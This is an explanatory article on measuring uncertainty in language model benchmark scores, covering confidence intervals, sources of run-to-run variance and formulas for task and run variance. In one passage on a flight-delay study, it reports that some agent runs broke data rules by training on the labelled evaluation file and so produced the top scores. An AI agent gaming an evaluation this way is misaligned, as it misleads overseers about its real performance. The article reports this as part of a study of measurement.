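# Statistical significance in language model benchmark comparisons: hierarchical bootstrap intervals and averages over a few runs

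## Scores, gains and confidence intervals

Researchers compare language models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for marking each answer right or wrong. A task may be an exam question, a mathematics problem or a software bug. The score is the share of tasks that the model solves, and papers usually rank models by it. Every score depends partly on luck, because a different selection of tasks would have produced a different score, and most models would also score differently on a second attempt at the same tasks. Statistical significance testing is the standard way to judge whether a gap between two scores is larger than luck alone would easily produce.

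In an invented example, a new model solves 310 of a benchmark's 500 tasks (62%), and the baseline, an older model used for comparison, solves 300 (60%). Each model has gone through the benchmark once. Most papers would report that the new model beats the baseline by 2 percentage points (pp), the unit for a difference between two percentages. That correctly describes these runs, but a lead of ten tasks out of 500 is weak evidence that the new model would beat the baseline again, or on other tasks of the same sort.

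Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, point out that a reported improvement of 3% might lead a company to adopt a new model or fund a line of research. They ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues for an agent to fix. One agent, built on Mistral's open-weight coding model Devstral-2, averaged 63.5%, with individual runs ranging from 61.8% to 65.0%. Reporting its worst run as the baseline and its best as a new model would show a 3.2-point improvement with no change to the agent.

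Safety work has the same weakness. Developers use benchmarks to find safety problems before release, and Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, writes that evaluations drive the choice of safety standards, among other things. A two-point fall in the share of harmful requests that a model carries out is as uncertain as a two-point gain in coding. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

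### From a score to an interval

A run is one complete pass of a model over the benchmark. With N tasks and R runs, the model attempts each task R times; in the example N is 500 and R is 1. The model has a success probability for each task, the chance that it solves the task on one attempt, which might be 0.95 for an easy question and 0.4 for a hard one. We can't observe these probabilities directly, because a single attempt yields only a 1 (solved) or a 0 (not solved). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the result on task i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average result on that task and εᵢ is a random part that averages zero. The true score is the average of the xᵢ, which the observed score estimates.

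The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, due to chance alone. If all the answers are independent of one another and each counts as 0 or 1, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/N). For the baseline this gives √(0.60 × 0.40/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 pp, and for the new model very nearly the same. A difference between two independent scores carries the chance errors of both, and the squares of the standard errors add up:

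√(2.17² + 2.19²) ≈ 3.1 pp

So the observed gap of 2 pp is smaller than the error one should expect in it.

A confidence interval is a range computed from the standard error so that, over many repetitions of the study, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. The interval for the example is therefore 2 ± 1.96 × 3.1 pp, or about −4 to +8 pp. The data are compatible with the new model being anywhere from 4 points worse than the baseline to 8 points better.

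The 2-point gain is nominal, meaning it is the observed difference with no allowance for chance. A gain is significant if its confidence interval excludes zero at the stated level, and this interval includes zero. By this method, two models' scores on 500 tasks must differ by about 6 pp, or 30 tasks, for the gain to be significant. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, a 2-point gain would need roughly 4,600 tasks to be significant.

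The calculation relies on the normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of items but fails on small, specialised ones, and they advise against it below a few hundred items. It should be safe enough for five hundred tasks with scores near 60%.

Large benchmarks can also fail to separate models, though at smaller gaps. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed a published ranking of nine models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Testing all 36 pairs of models makes false positives more likely, so the analysis used a stricter threshold for significance. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were then not significant. Only the models' average scores were public, so the analysis could not compare them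 task by task, which is usually a more sensitive method. Chandrahas therefore treats three as an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps.

Many papers give a p-value beside the interval or in place of it. *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance by Wasserstein and Lazar, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than the observed one. In the example, the statistical model assumes that the new model and the baseline are equally good and that all answers are independent. A gap of at least 2 points in either direction would then occur in about 52% of studies, so p is 0.52. Because the calculation assumes the models are equally good, p is not the probability that they are. When the p-value and the 95% interval are computed with matching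 methods, p is below 0.05 exactly when the interval excludes zero. The interval is more useful because it also shows how large or small the gain could be.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the procedure that produces the interval. If someone repeated the whole study a thousand times, each time with 500 fresh tasks and a fresh run of both models, the ends of the interval would vary. About 950 of the thousand intervals would contain the true gain, provided that the formula's assumptions hold. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called the coverage. When the assumptions fail, a "95%" interval may have a coverage of 80% or less.

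The 95% confidence interval from −4 to +8 either contains the true gain or does not, so it is wrong to say that the gain has a 95% chance of lying inside it (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes this mistake to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. If the "new model" is just the baseline with one sentence of its prompt reworded, there is good reason to expect a true gain close to zero, but the formula for the interval does not use that knowledge. To make a probability statement about the gain, one must add a prior distribution, an explicit assumption about which gains are plausible, and compute a Bayesian credible interval instead.

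*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret these statistics. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4. All six were false, including the statement that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying in that range. About 2% of the participants rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have since criticised the questionnaire's design, but later studies with the same questions also found high error rates.

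Three further misreadings matter for anyone who reads benchmark tables.

- An interval is not a forecast of the next study. Greenland and colleagues calculate that, under ideal conditions, a 95% interval contains the estimate from an identical second study only 83% of the time.
- Two overlapping intervals do not rule out a significant difference. In the example each score has its own interval of about ±4.3 pp, so the two overlap until the gap reaches about 8.5 pp, yet the gap becomes significant at about 6 pp. One has to compute the interval for the difference.
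- An interval that includes zero does not show that the gain is zero. Readers make this mistake less often when they see the interval: in Australian studies that Lytsy and colleagues review, 39% of students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when it came as a significance test, against 13% when it came as a confidence interval.

### These tasks, or tasks like these

Asking whether the new model is better can mean asking whether it is better on these 500 tasks (the fixed-benchmark question) or on tasks of this kind, of which the 500 are a sample (the population question).

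Miller's analysis addresses the population question, treating a benchmark's tasks as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible tasks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language version of the same work, calls this a "question universe" and describes the aim as measuring skill apart from the luck of the draw. Readers usually care about the population question. A company choosing a coding model will use it on the company's own bugs, so the bugs in the benchmark matter only as a guide. The fixed-benchmark question makes sense when the tasks themselves matter, for example when a safety team keeps a list of 500 dangerous requests and wants to know whether the new version refuses more of them.

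If both models in the example always gave the same answer to the same task, every further run would again yield 62% and 60%. It would then be certain that the new model solves ten more of these 500 tasks than the baseline. It would still be unclear whether the new model is better at such tasks in general, because another 500 tasks might well have favoured the baseline.

Real models show a milder form of this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates 22 models on three benchmarks. It separates "benchmark accuracy", which belongs to the fixed-benchmark question, from "generalized accuracy", which belongs to the population question. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy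 but not in generalized accuracy. Also according to the summary, the simple method used above, which builds an interval from the plain average and its standard error, is valid for the population question. Its interval is too wide for the fixed-benchmark question because it includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is fixed there. The ±6 pp therefore answers the population question, and it is often wider than necessary, since both models faced the same tasks and a paired comparison can use that to narrow the interval.

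A paper that claims its model is "better at mathematics" is making a claim about a population of tasks, so it needs the population interval rather than the narrower one. This holds even though benchmark tasks are rarely drawn at random from a defined pool. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their tasks, while 39.3% relied wholly or partly on whatever data were easily available. The review gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers. No confidence interval accounts for this kind of skewed selection, so the population interval is the minimum uncertainty for a claim about the population.

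### The layout of the data

All of these calculations start from a table like the one below, which shows a few invented rows for a software benchmark with three runs per model. The running example has only the two "run 1" columns. A 1 marks a solved task. The source is the group of related tasks that a task belongs to, which here is the code repository it came from. In other benchmarks, the source might be a template from which the developers generated many variants.

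| Source | Task | New model, run 1 | New model, run 2 | New model, run 3 | Baseline, run 1 | Baseline, run 2 | Baseline, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Repository A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repository A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repository B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repository B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … |

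The average of a column is the score of one run. The average of a model's three cells in a row roughly estimates its probability of solving that task. Neither model ever solves task 3 and both always solve task 4, but the results on task 5 vary from run to run. In a file, it is more convenient to store one line per attempt, and the software that Chandrahas describes uses this format. It requires columns for the task, the model and the score, and allows optional columns for the benchmark subset and the attempt number. The running example fills 1,000 such lines. A paper that reports only "62% against 60%" leaves out nearly all of this data, so nobody can redo the analysis with a better method.

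The simple interval assumes that the answers it counts are independent. Three runs give 1,500 answers per model, but putting 1,500 into the formula in place of 500 would wrongly reduce the standard error of a score from 2.2 to 1.3 pp. Three attempts at one task are far from independent, since a model that fails task 3 once will probably fail it again. Tasks from one source can also resemble each other. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 for an Anthropic model by treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. If the 500 tasks in the example come from a handful of repositories, ±6 pp may be much too narrow.

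## Why repeated runs of the same model give different scores

In the invented table above, each model solves task 5 in one run and fails it in the other two, although neither model changed between runs. Such variation comes from how language models generate text, from rounding in hardware arithmetic and, when the model works as an agent, from its software environment.

### Random sampling and the temperature setting

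A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens: each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% at temperature 1. The same scores give 60%, 38% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and 43%, 38% and 19% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

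A model samples thousands of tokens to write a long answer, so two attempts at temperature 1 almost never match word for word. Most of the differences don't affect the score. A task's result varies between runs only if some likely continuations lead to a right answer and others to a wrong one.

Evaluators often can't use greedy decoding to try to remove this variation, because many current models don't offer it. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, that model, launched in June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1 or no setting at all. Other models silently ignore the setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, requested temperature 0 on every call. OpenAI's reasoning models returned no error, but the setting had no effect on them. Two responses reached the same correct answer through different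 derivations, and their hidden reasoning differed in length by about 13%.

### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Greedy decoding, where available, removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still shift slightly between runs. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In a format that keeps three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240.

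Graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers by dividing them among many cores, and the order of addition depends on how the numbers are divided. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attributed changes in that order to thread scheduling, meaning which parallel computation finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes and rejects that explanation. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times returns the same result each time, and generating text with a language model typically involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

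The lab attributes the differences to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. The same prompt sent twice can therefore produce slightly different probabilities because the server was busier the second time. The change looks random to the user, even though the server would return identical results if it received exactly the same set of requests again.

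These tiny rounding differences change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, the probabilities were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so the software picked "have" instead. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the numerical noise in token probabilities on several GPUs and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Long answers are more likely to change because they contain more tokens at which a near-tie can occur.

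Thinking Machines Lab tested how often this happens by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and asking for 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's place of birth as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The replacement software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of it and 26 seconds with the standard software.

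Evaluators care more about identical scores than identical text, so Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores vary. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 pp across the 12 set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 contest problems, and 1.04 pp on the 500 problems of MATH500. With a 32-bit format, these standard deviations fell to zero and 0.12 pp. Benchmarks of a few dozen problems are clearly vulnerable, but the effect also matters on larger ones, since a standard deviation of 1 pp is half the gain in the running example.

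Engineers have since made deterministic serving more practical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, widely used open-source software for running language models, that its developers built on the lab's work. This mode removes the batch effect, but different types of GPU can still give different results. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of addition in the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic and got bit-identical results from those layers on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. However, evaluators who use a model through a company's API usually can't choose the software or hardware.

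### Tools, time limits and memory in agent tasks

A chatbot answering an exam question depends only on its own computation, but a coding agent also installs packages, runs tests and waits for replies from servers. Any of these steps can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports running the same Claude model under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark's developers recommend an amount of processing power and memory for each task. The strictest setting shut down an agent's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the most generous set no limit.

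Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest resource limit to 0.5% with no limit. The score hardly changed up to three times the recommended resources (p = 0.40), because most of the agents that crashed would have failed the task anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 pp while errors fell by only another 1.6 pp, because the extra memory let agents use otherwise impossible approaches, such as installing large libraries. The score was 6 pp higher with no limit than under the strictest one. Anthropic also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each. These tasks need less memory, and giving them five times as much raised the score by 1.54 pp.

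Scores vary partly by chance, because a brief spike in memory use may exceed the memory limit in one run but not in the next. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because its API responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though it did not measure this.

### How one early difference changes a whole agent run

A model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own earlier output and the results of any tools it has used, so a single different token changes the probabilities of everything that follows. Two runs that differ in this way may still reach the same conclusion in a short answer. But an agent acts on what it writes, so a different phrase can lead it to run a different command, get different information and form a different plan.

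Bjarnason and colleagues traced this process and measured the resulting spread in scores. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding agents; and Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, which are programs that give a model its tools and pass the results back to it. One was nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote, and the other was R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers used in its training. They tested every pairing at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at temperature 0, which made 12 configurations. With ten runs of 500 tasks for each configuration, there were 60,000 attempts in total.

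| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature: mean ± standard deviation | Temperature 0: mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
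| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a single run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 pp. The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 pp. If the new model and the baseline in the running example were really the same model, with a standard deviation of 1.1 pp, two single runs on the same 500 tasks would differ by 2 pp or more about one time in five.

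Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings, and in four of them it was higher. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so none of the four increases is significant on its own. The spread persists at temperature 0, but there are too few runs to show that temperature 0 makes it worse. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 pp on nano-agent and 15 pp on R2E-Gym.

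Scores vary between runs because an agent solves some tasks on only some of its attempts. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, the researchers estimate that at least one of five attempts would succeed on 52.9% of tasks, and all five would succeed on 15.5%. The outcome would therefore vary between attempts on about 37% of tasks. The same calculation gives about 27% for Devstral-2 on nano-agent.

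The researchers then compared pairs of runs token by token to find where they first differed. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference came at the 5th token after the prompt at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. With Qwen3-32B, it came at the 9th token at temperature 0.6 and the 32nd at temperature 0. Runs with greedy decoding (temperature 0) diverged later, but still typically within the first 1% of the run, so nearly all of the agent's work came after they diverged.

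One of their examples is a small addition to Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages produced by Paginator, the part of Django that divides long lists into pages. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice on nano-agent at temperature 0, and the runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

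The first run guessed which file contained the class and searched only that file. The guess was right, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the task failed. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the code, found the correct place and solved the task. Two runs can therefore differ this much after a trivial difference in wording. The wording may not have decided the outcome, though, because rounding differences continued to affect both runs after the 94th token, and either could have gone right or wrong at a later step.

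### The spread in other studies

These three models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, but the scores of stronger models vary too. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and modify 32 web applications, ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models three times each. On a score from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose scores in the ranking were only 0.001 apart. Three runs give an even rougher estimate of the standard deviation than ten, so it is uncertain whether Fable 5's scores vary that much less.

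A benchmark score averages over many tasks, which hides much of the variation in each one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task, in which an agent had to improve working code that trains a model to predict whether a flight will leave late. The researchers tested the trained model on a million flights the agent never saw and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. They ran each of the six pairings of three scaffolds and two open-weight language models 52 times, for a total of 312 runs, with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine.

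The starting code scored 0.7148, and the averages of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. Repeated runs of the same pairing varied more than that, with a typical standard deviation of 0.0107. When two pairings used the same model, the one with the lower 52-run average had the higher three-run average in 28% to 44% of the possible comparisons. Scores varied between runs because the agents wrote different programs. Retraining the same finished program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002.

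Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs in the study. The figures above exclude all ten runs. Including them raises the typical standard deviation to 0.0133, so occasional cheating increases the spread as well as inflating scores. The study covered only one task, and the spread may be very different on others.

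*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each configuration 30 times on six sets of tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnet writing. It tested ten reasoning strategies, such as taking a vote among several sampled answers or searching a tree of partial solutions, on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. It also compared 12 models that answered directly. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document, the top strategy outscored the runner-up in 77% of paired runs, and the top model outscored the runner-up in 88%. A study with one run per strategy would therefore have found the top two strategies tied or in the wrong order about one time in four.

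They also changed one possible cause at a time to see whether the spread in scores would shrink. Temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 produced similar spreads, and in some cases the spread was wider at 0. Some strategies involve random choices that the temperature setting doesn't control. More reasoning effort raised the cost without reliably improving the scores or making them more consistent. Only one change in this set narrowed the spread. For strategies that ask a model to rate partial solutions, they replaced the model's ratings with correct ones on an arithmetic puzzle where a program can check the ratings exactly. This also raised the average score.

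### What repetition does not average out

The causes described so far can push a score up in one run and down in the next, so their effects shrink when researchers average several runs. Other influences, such as the prompt wording, the scaffold, the memory limit and the rules for reading the model's answer, are the same in every run. They shift every score in the same direction, so averaging even a hundred runs does not reduce the shift.

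In the clearest example, from the table above, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% on nano-agent and 34.9% on R2E-Gym, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.5 pp. Ten more runs would make each average more precise but would not bring them closer together. Potatmitis and colleagues found the same pattern when they rewrote their prompts and corrected their parsers, the programs that extract the final answer from a model's text. Average scores rose for every strategy, but the width of the confidence intervals barely changed.

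Tasks can also contain errors that stay the same in every run. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, based on an audit, that about 30% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Evaluators may also leave tasks out. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that scores 62% on those 477 tasks could score anywhere from 59.1% to 63.7% on all 500, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23, and repeated runs on the 477 can't narrow that range.

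A fixed choice often affects one model more than the other, which distorts the comparison more than an equal effect would. On one Terminal-Bench task, Anthropic found that some models start by installing many data-science libraries, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any of the solution. Others write the necessary mathematics from scratch and need little memory, so the limit affects which model scores higher. The problem is worse when the two models run under different conditions. If the baseline in the running example had run with the standard memory and the new model with five times as much, a difference like the 1.54 pp on SWE-bench would account for most of the 2 pp gain, and it would recur in every repetition. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 pp until evaluators have documented and matched the configurations.

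Some influences are hard to classify because they stay fixed for a while and then change. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so runs on different days started from different prompts. In comparisons that spanned two days, up to 37.6% of prompts gave diverging answers for this reason alone. The effect looked like a difference between GPUs until the researchers held the date constant. Ten runs on one afternoon share the date, the server software and much of the server load, so they can agree with one another more closely than with a run a month later. Anthropic recommends running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days, which lets averaging reduce some of the error from these influences.

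Scoring can also be random. A test suite usually gives the same result each time it checks the same program, but a language model that grades answers is subject to all the sources of variation described above. Potatmitis and colleagues used such a grader for one of their six sets of tasks and acknowledge that it may account for part of the spread they measured there. Evaluators can measure the grader's variation separately by grading one saved set of answers several times, since any difference between the scores must then come from the grader.

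## Task variance and run variance: what repetition can reduce

Averaging several runs removes part of the chance error in a score. It helps a lot if the model's results vary widely between runs, but little if most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because every run uses the same tasks. Statisticians compare these two sources of error by their variances. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is the square of the standard deviation, and variances from independent causes add up.

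The task variance, σ²_task, measures how much the model's success probability differs from task to task. The run variance, σ²_run, is the variance of a single attempt at a given task, averaged over tasks. An attempt that succeeds with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5.

In the running example, each model has a task variance of 0.18 and a run variance of 0.06. The baseline would have these values if, for instance, it always solved 240 of the 500 tasks, never solved 140, and had a 50% chance on each of the other 120. It would solve 300 tasks on average, or 60%. Only the 120 uncertain tasks contribute to the run variance, which is 120 × 0.25/500 = 0.06. The task variance is the average squared distance of the tasks' success probabilities from 0.6, which is (240 × 0.16 + 140 × 0.36 + 120 × 0.01)/500 = 0.18.

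### The variance of an average score

Suppose a model attempts each of N tasks R times, and the attempts are independent. For a task with success probability p, the share of successful attempts has variance p(1 − p)/R. Across tasks, these shares differ for two reasons: the success probabilities themselves differ, which contributes σ²_task, and each share contains some luck, which contributes σ²_run/R on average. Averaging over N independently drawn tasks divides the sum by N. For the population question, the variance of the score is therefore

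(σ²_task + σ²_run/R) / N

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also derive this formula by counting pairs of attempts. Two attempts at the same task share a success probability, so their outcomes have covariance σ²_task. With R attempts there are R² pairs, counting each attempt's pairing with itself. All R² pairs contribute σ²_task, but only the R self-pairings also contribute σ²_run. Dividing the total by R² gives σ²_task + σ²_run/R, so more runs reduce the run variance term and leave the task variance unchanged.

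For the fixed-benchmark question, only the luck of the attempts matters, and the variance is

σ²_run / (N × R)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. For one model in the running example, the two formulas give these values:

| Runs | Standard error, population question | Standard error, fixed-benchmark question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 pp | 1.10 pp |
| 3 | 2.00 pp | 0.63 pp |
| 5 | 1.96 pp | 0.49 pp |
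| 10 | 1.93 pp | 0.35 pp |
| Unlimited | 1.90 pp | 0 |

Running the 500 tasks three times instead of once reduces the population standard error by only 9%, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than 13%. Adding 500 new tasks would help far more, since one run over 1,000 tasks gives a standard error of 1.55 pp with two thirds as many attempts as three runs over 500. For the fixed-benchmark question, three runs reduce the standard error by 42%. Repeated runs are therefore worthwhile for the safety team, which has a fixed list of requests, but help the company choosing a coding model very little.

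Miller notes that when a model answers a multiple-choice question in a single token, without written reasoning, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the success probability. This removes the run variance entirely, as unlimited runs would.

### Estimating the two parts

You can't tell from a single run how the variance divides into its two parts. Suppose the baseline solves 300 of the 500 tasks. It might always solve those 300 and never the other 200, in which case the task variance is 0.24 and the run variance is zero. Or it might have a 60% chance on every task, in which case the task variance is zero and the run variance is 0.24. Both cases can produce a column with 300 ones and 200 zeros, so a single run gives only the sum of the two variances, 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24.

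With R = 1, the formula for the population question depends only on the sum σ²_task + σ²_run, so the simple interval from a single run is valid for that question. The standard error for the fixed-benchmark question depends on σ²_run alone, so after one run it could be anything from zero to 2.19 pp.

Two runs are enough to separate the parts. Let p̂ be the share of successful attempts on a task. The unbiased estimators, which are right on average over many repetitions of the study, are

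- run variance: the average over all tasks of p̂(1 − p̂) × R/(R − 1)
- task variance: the variance of p̂ across tasks, minus the estimated run variance divided by R

The factor R/(R − 1) is needed because p̂ is computed from the same attempts, which makes their scatter around p̂ smaller than their scatter around the true success probability. With two runs, the first estimator reduces to half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. In the example, two runs would disagree on about half of the 120 uncertain tasks, which is 60 tasks or 12% of all tasks, so the estimate is about 0.06.

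With three runs, the typical result would be 255 tasks solved three times, 45 solved twice, 45 solved once and 155 never solved. Only the 90 tasks with mixed results contribute to the first estimator. Each has p̂(1 − p̂) = 2/9, so the average over all 500 tasks is 0.04, and multiplying by 3/2 gives 0.06. The variance of p̂ across tasks is 0.20. Subtracting 0.06/3 leaves 0.18.

Without that subtraction, the estimated task variance is too large, especially with few runs. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require tools. They estimated the task variance from the spread of p̂ without the subtraction. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the estimated share of variance due to differences between tasks fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. They recommend at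 least 32 runs on such questions for the estimate to settle. But most of that fall is expected from the missing subtraction, so an unbiased estimator should need fewer runs.

Adding tasks does not remove this bias. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the task part of the variance for differences between models on MATH500, using five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimate's typical relative error was still 70% with 2,000 resampled questions.

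Estimating the run variance from task-level results is much more precise than taking the standard deviation of the R overall scores, which discards most of the information. In Wang's simulation of five runs over 100 coin-flip tasks, the variance of the estimate from overall scores was about 500 times that of the task-level estimate, so its errors were about 22 times as large. The task-level estimate assumes that random variation is independent across tasks. It therefore misses effects that lower the results of a whole run, such as an overloaded server, though these do appear in the overall scores. A spread between runs much larger than the task-level estimate predicts suggests that the assumption is wrong.

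### What goes wrong when every answer counts as independent

Pooling the 1,500 answers from three runs as if they were independent gives a standard error of 1.26 pp, which is wrong for both questions. The correct standard error for the population question is 2.00 pp, about 1.6 times the pooled figure. For the fixed-benchmark question it is 0.63 pp, and the pooled figure is twice that because it counts differences between tasks as error.

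The size of the mistake depends on the intraclass correlation, σ²_task/(σ²_task + σ²_run). This is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same task. It is 1 if every attempt at a task has the same result and 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the model. In the example it is 0.18/0.24 = 0.75. For the population question, pooling understates the variance by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

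1 + (R − 1) × intraclass correlation

With three runs this is 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5, and its square root is the factor of 1.6 above. The 1,500 answers therefore contain as much information about the population as 600 independent answers would, and unlimited runs would raise that number only to 667.

Milletarì and Kundu show the effect in a simulation with 20 tasks, whose success probabilities they drew evenly between 0 and 1. After 20 runs, the average score was 48.25%. The correct population standard error was 7.3 pp, and the pooled one was 2.5 pp, about a third as large. When they continued to 100 runs, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, but the correct one remained large because there were still only 20 tasks.

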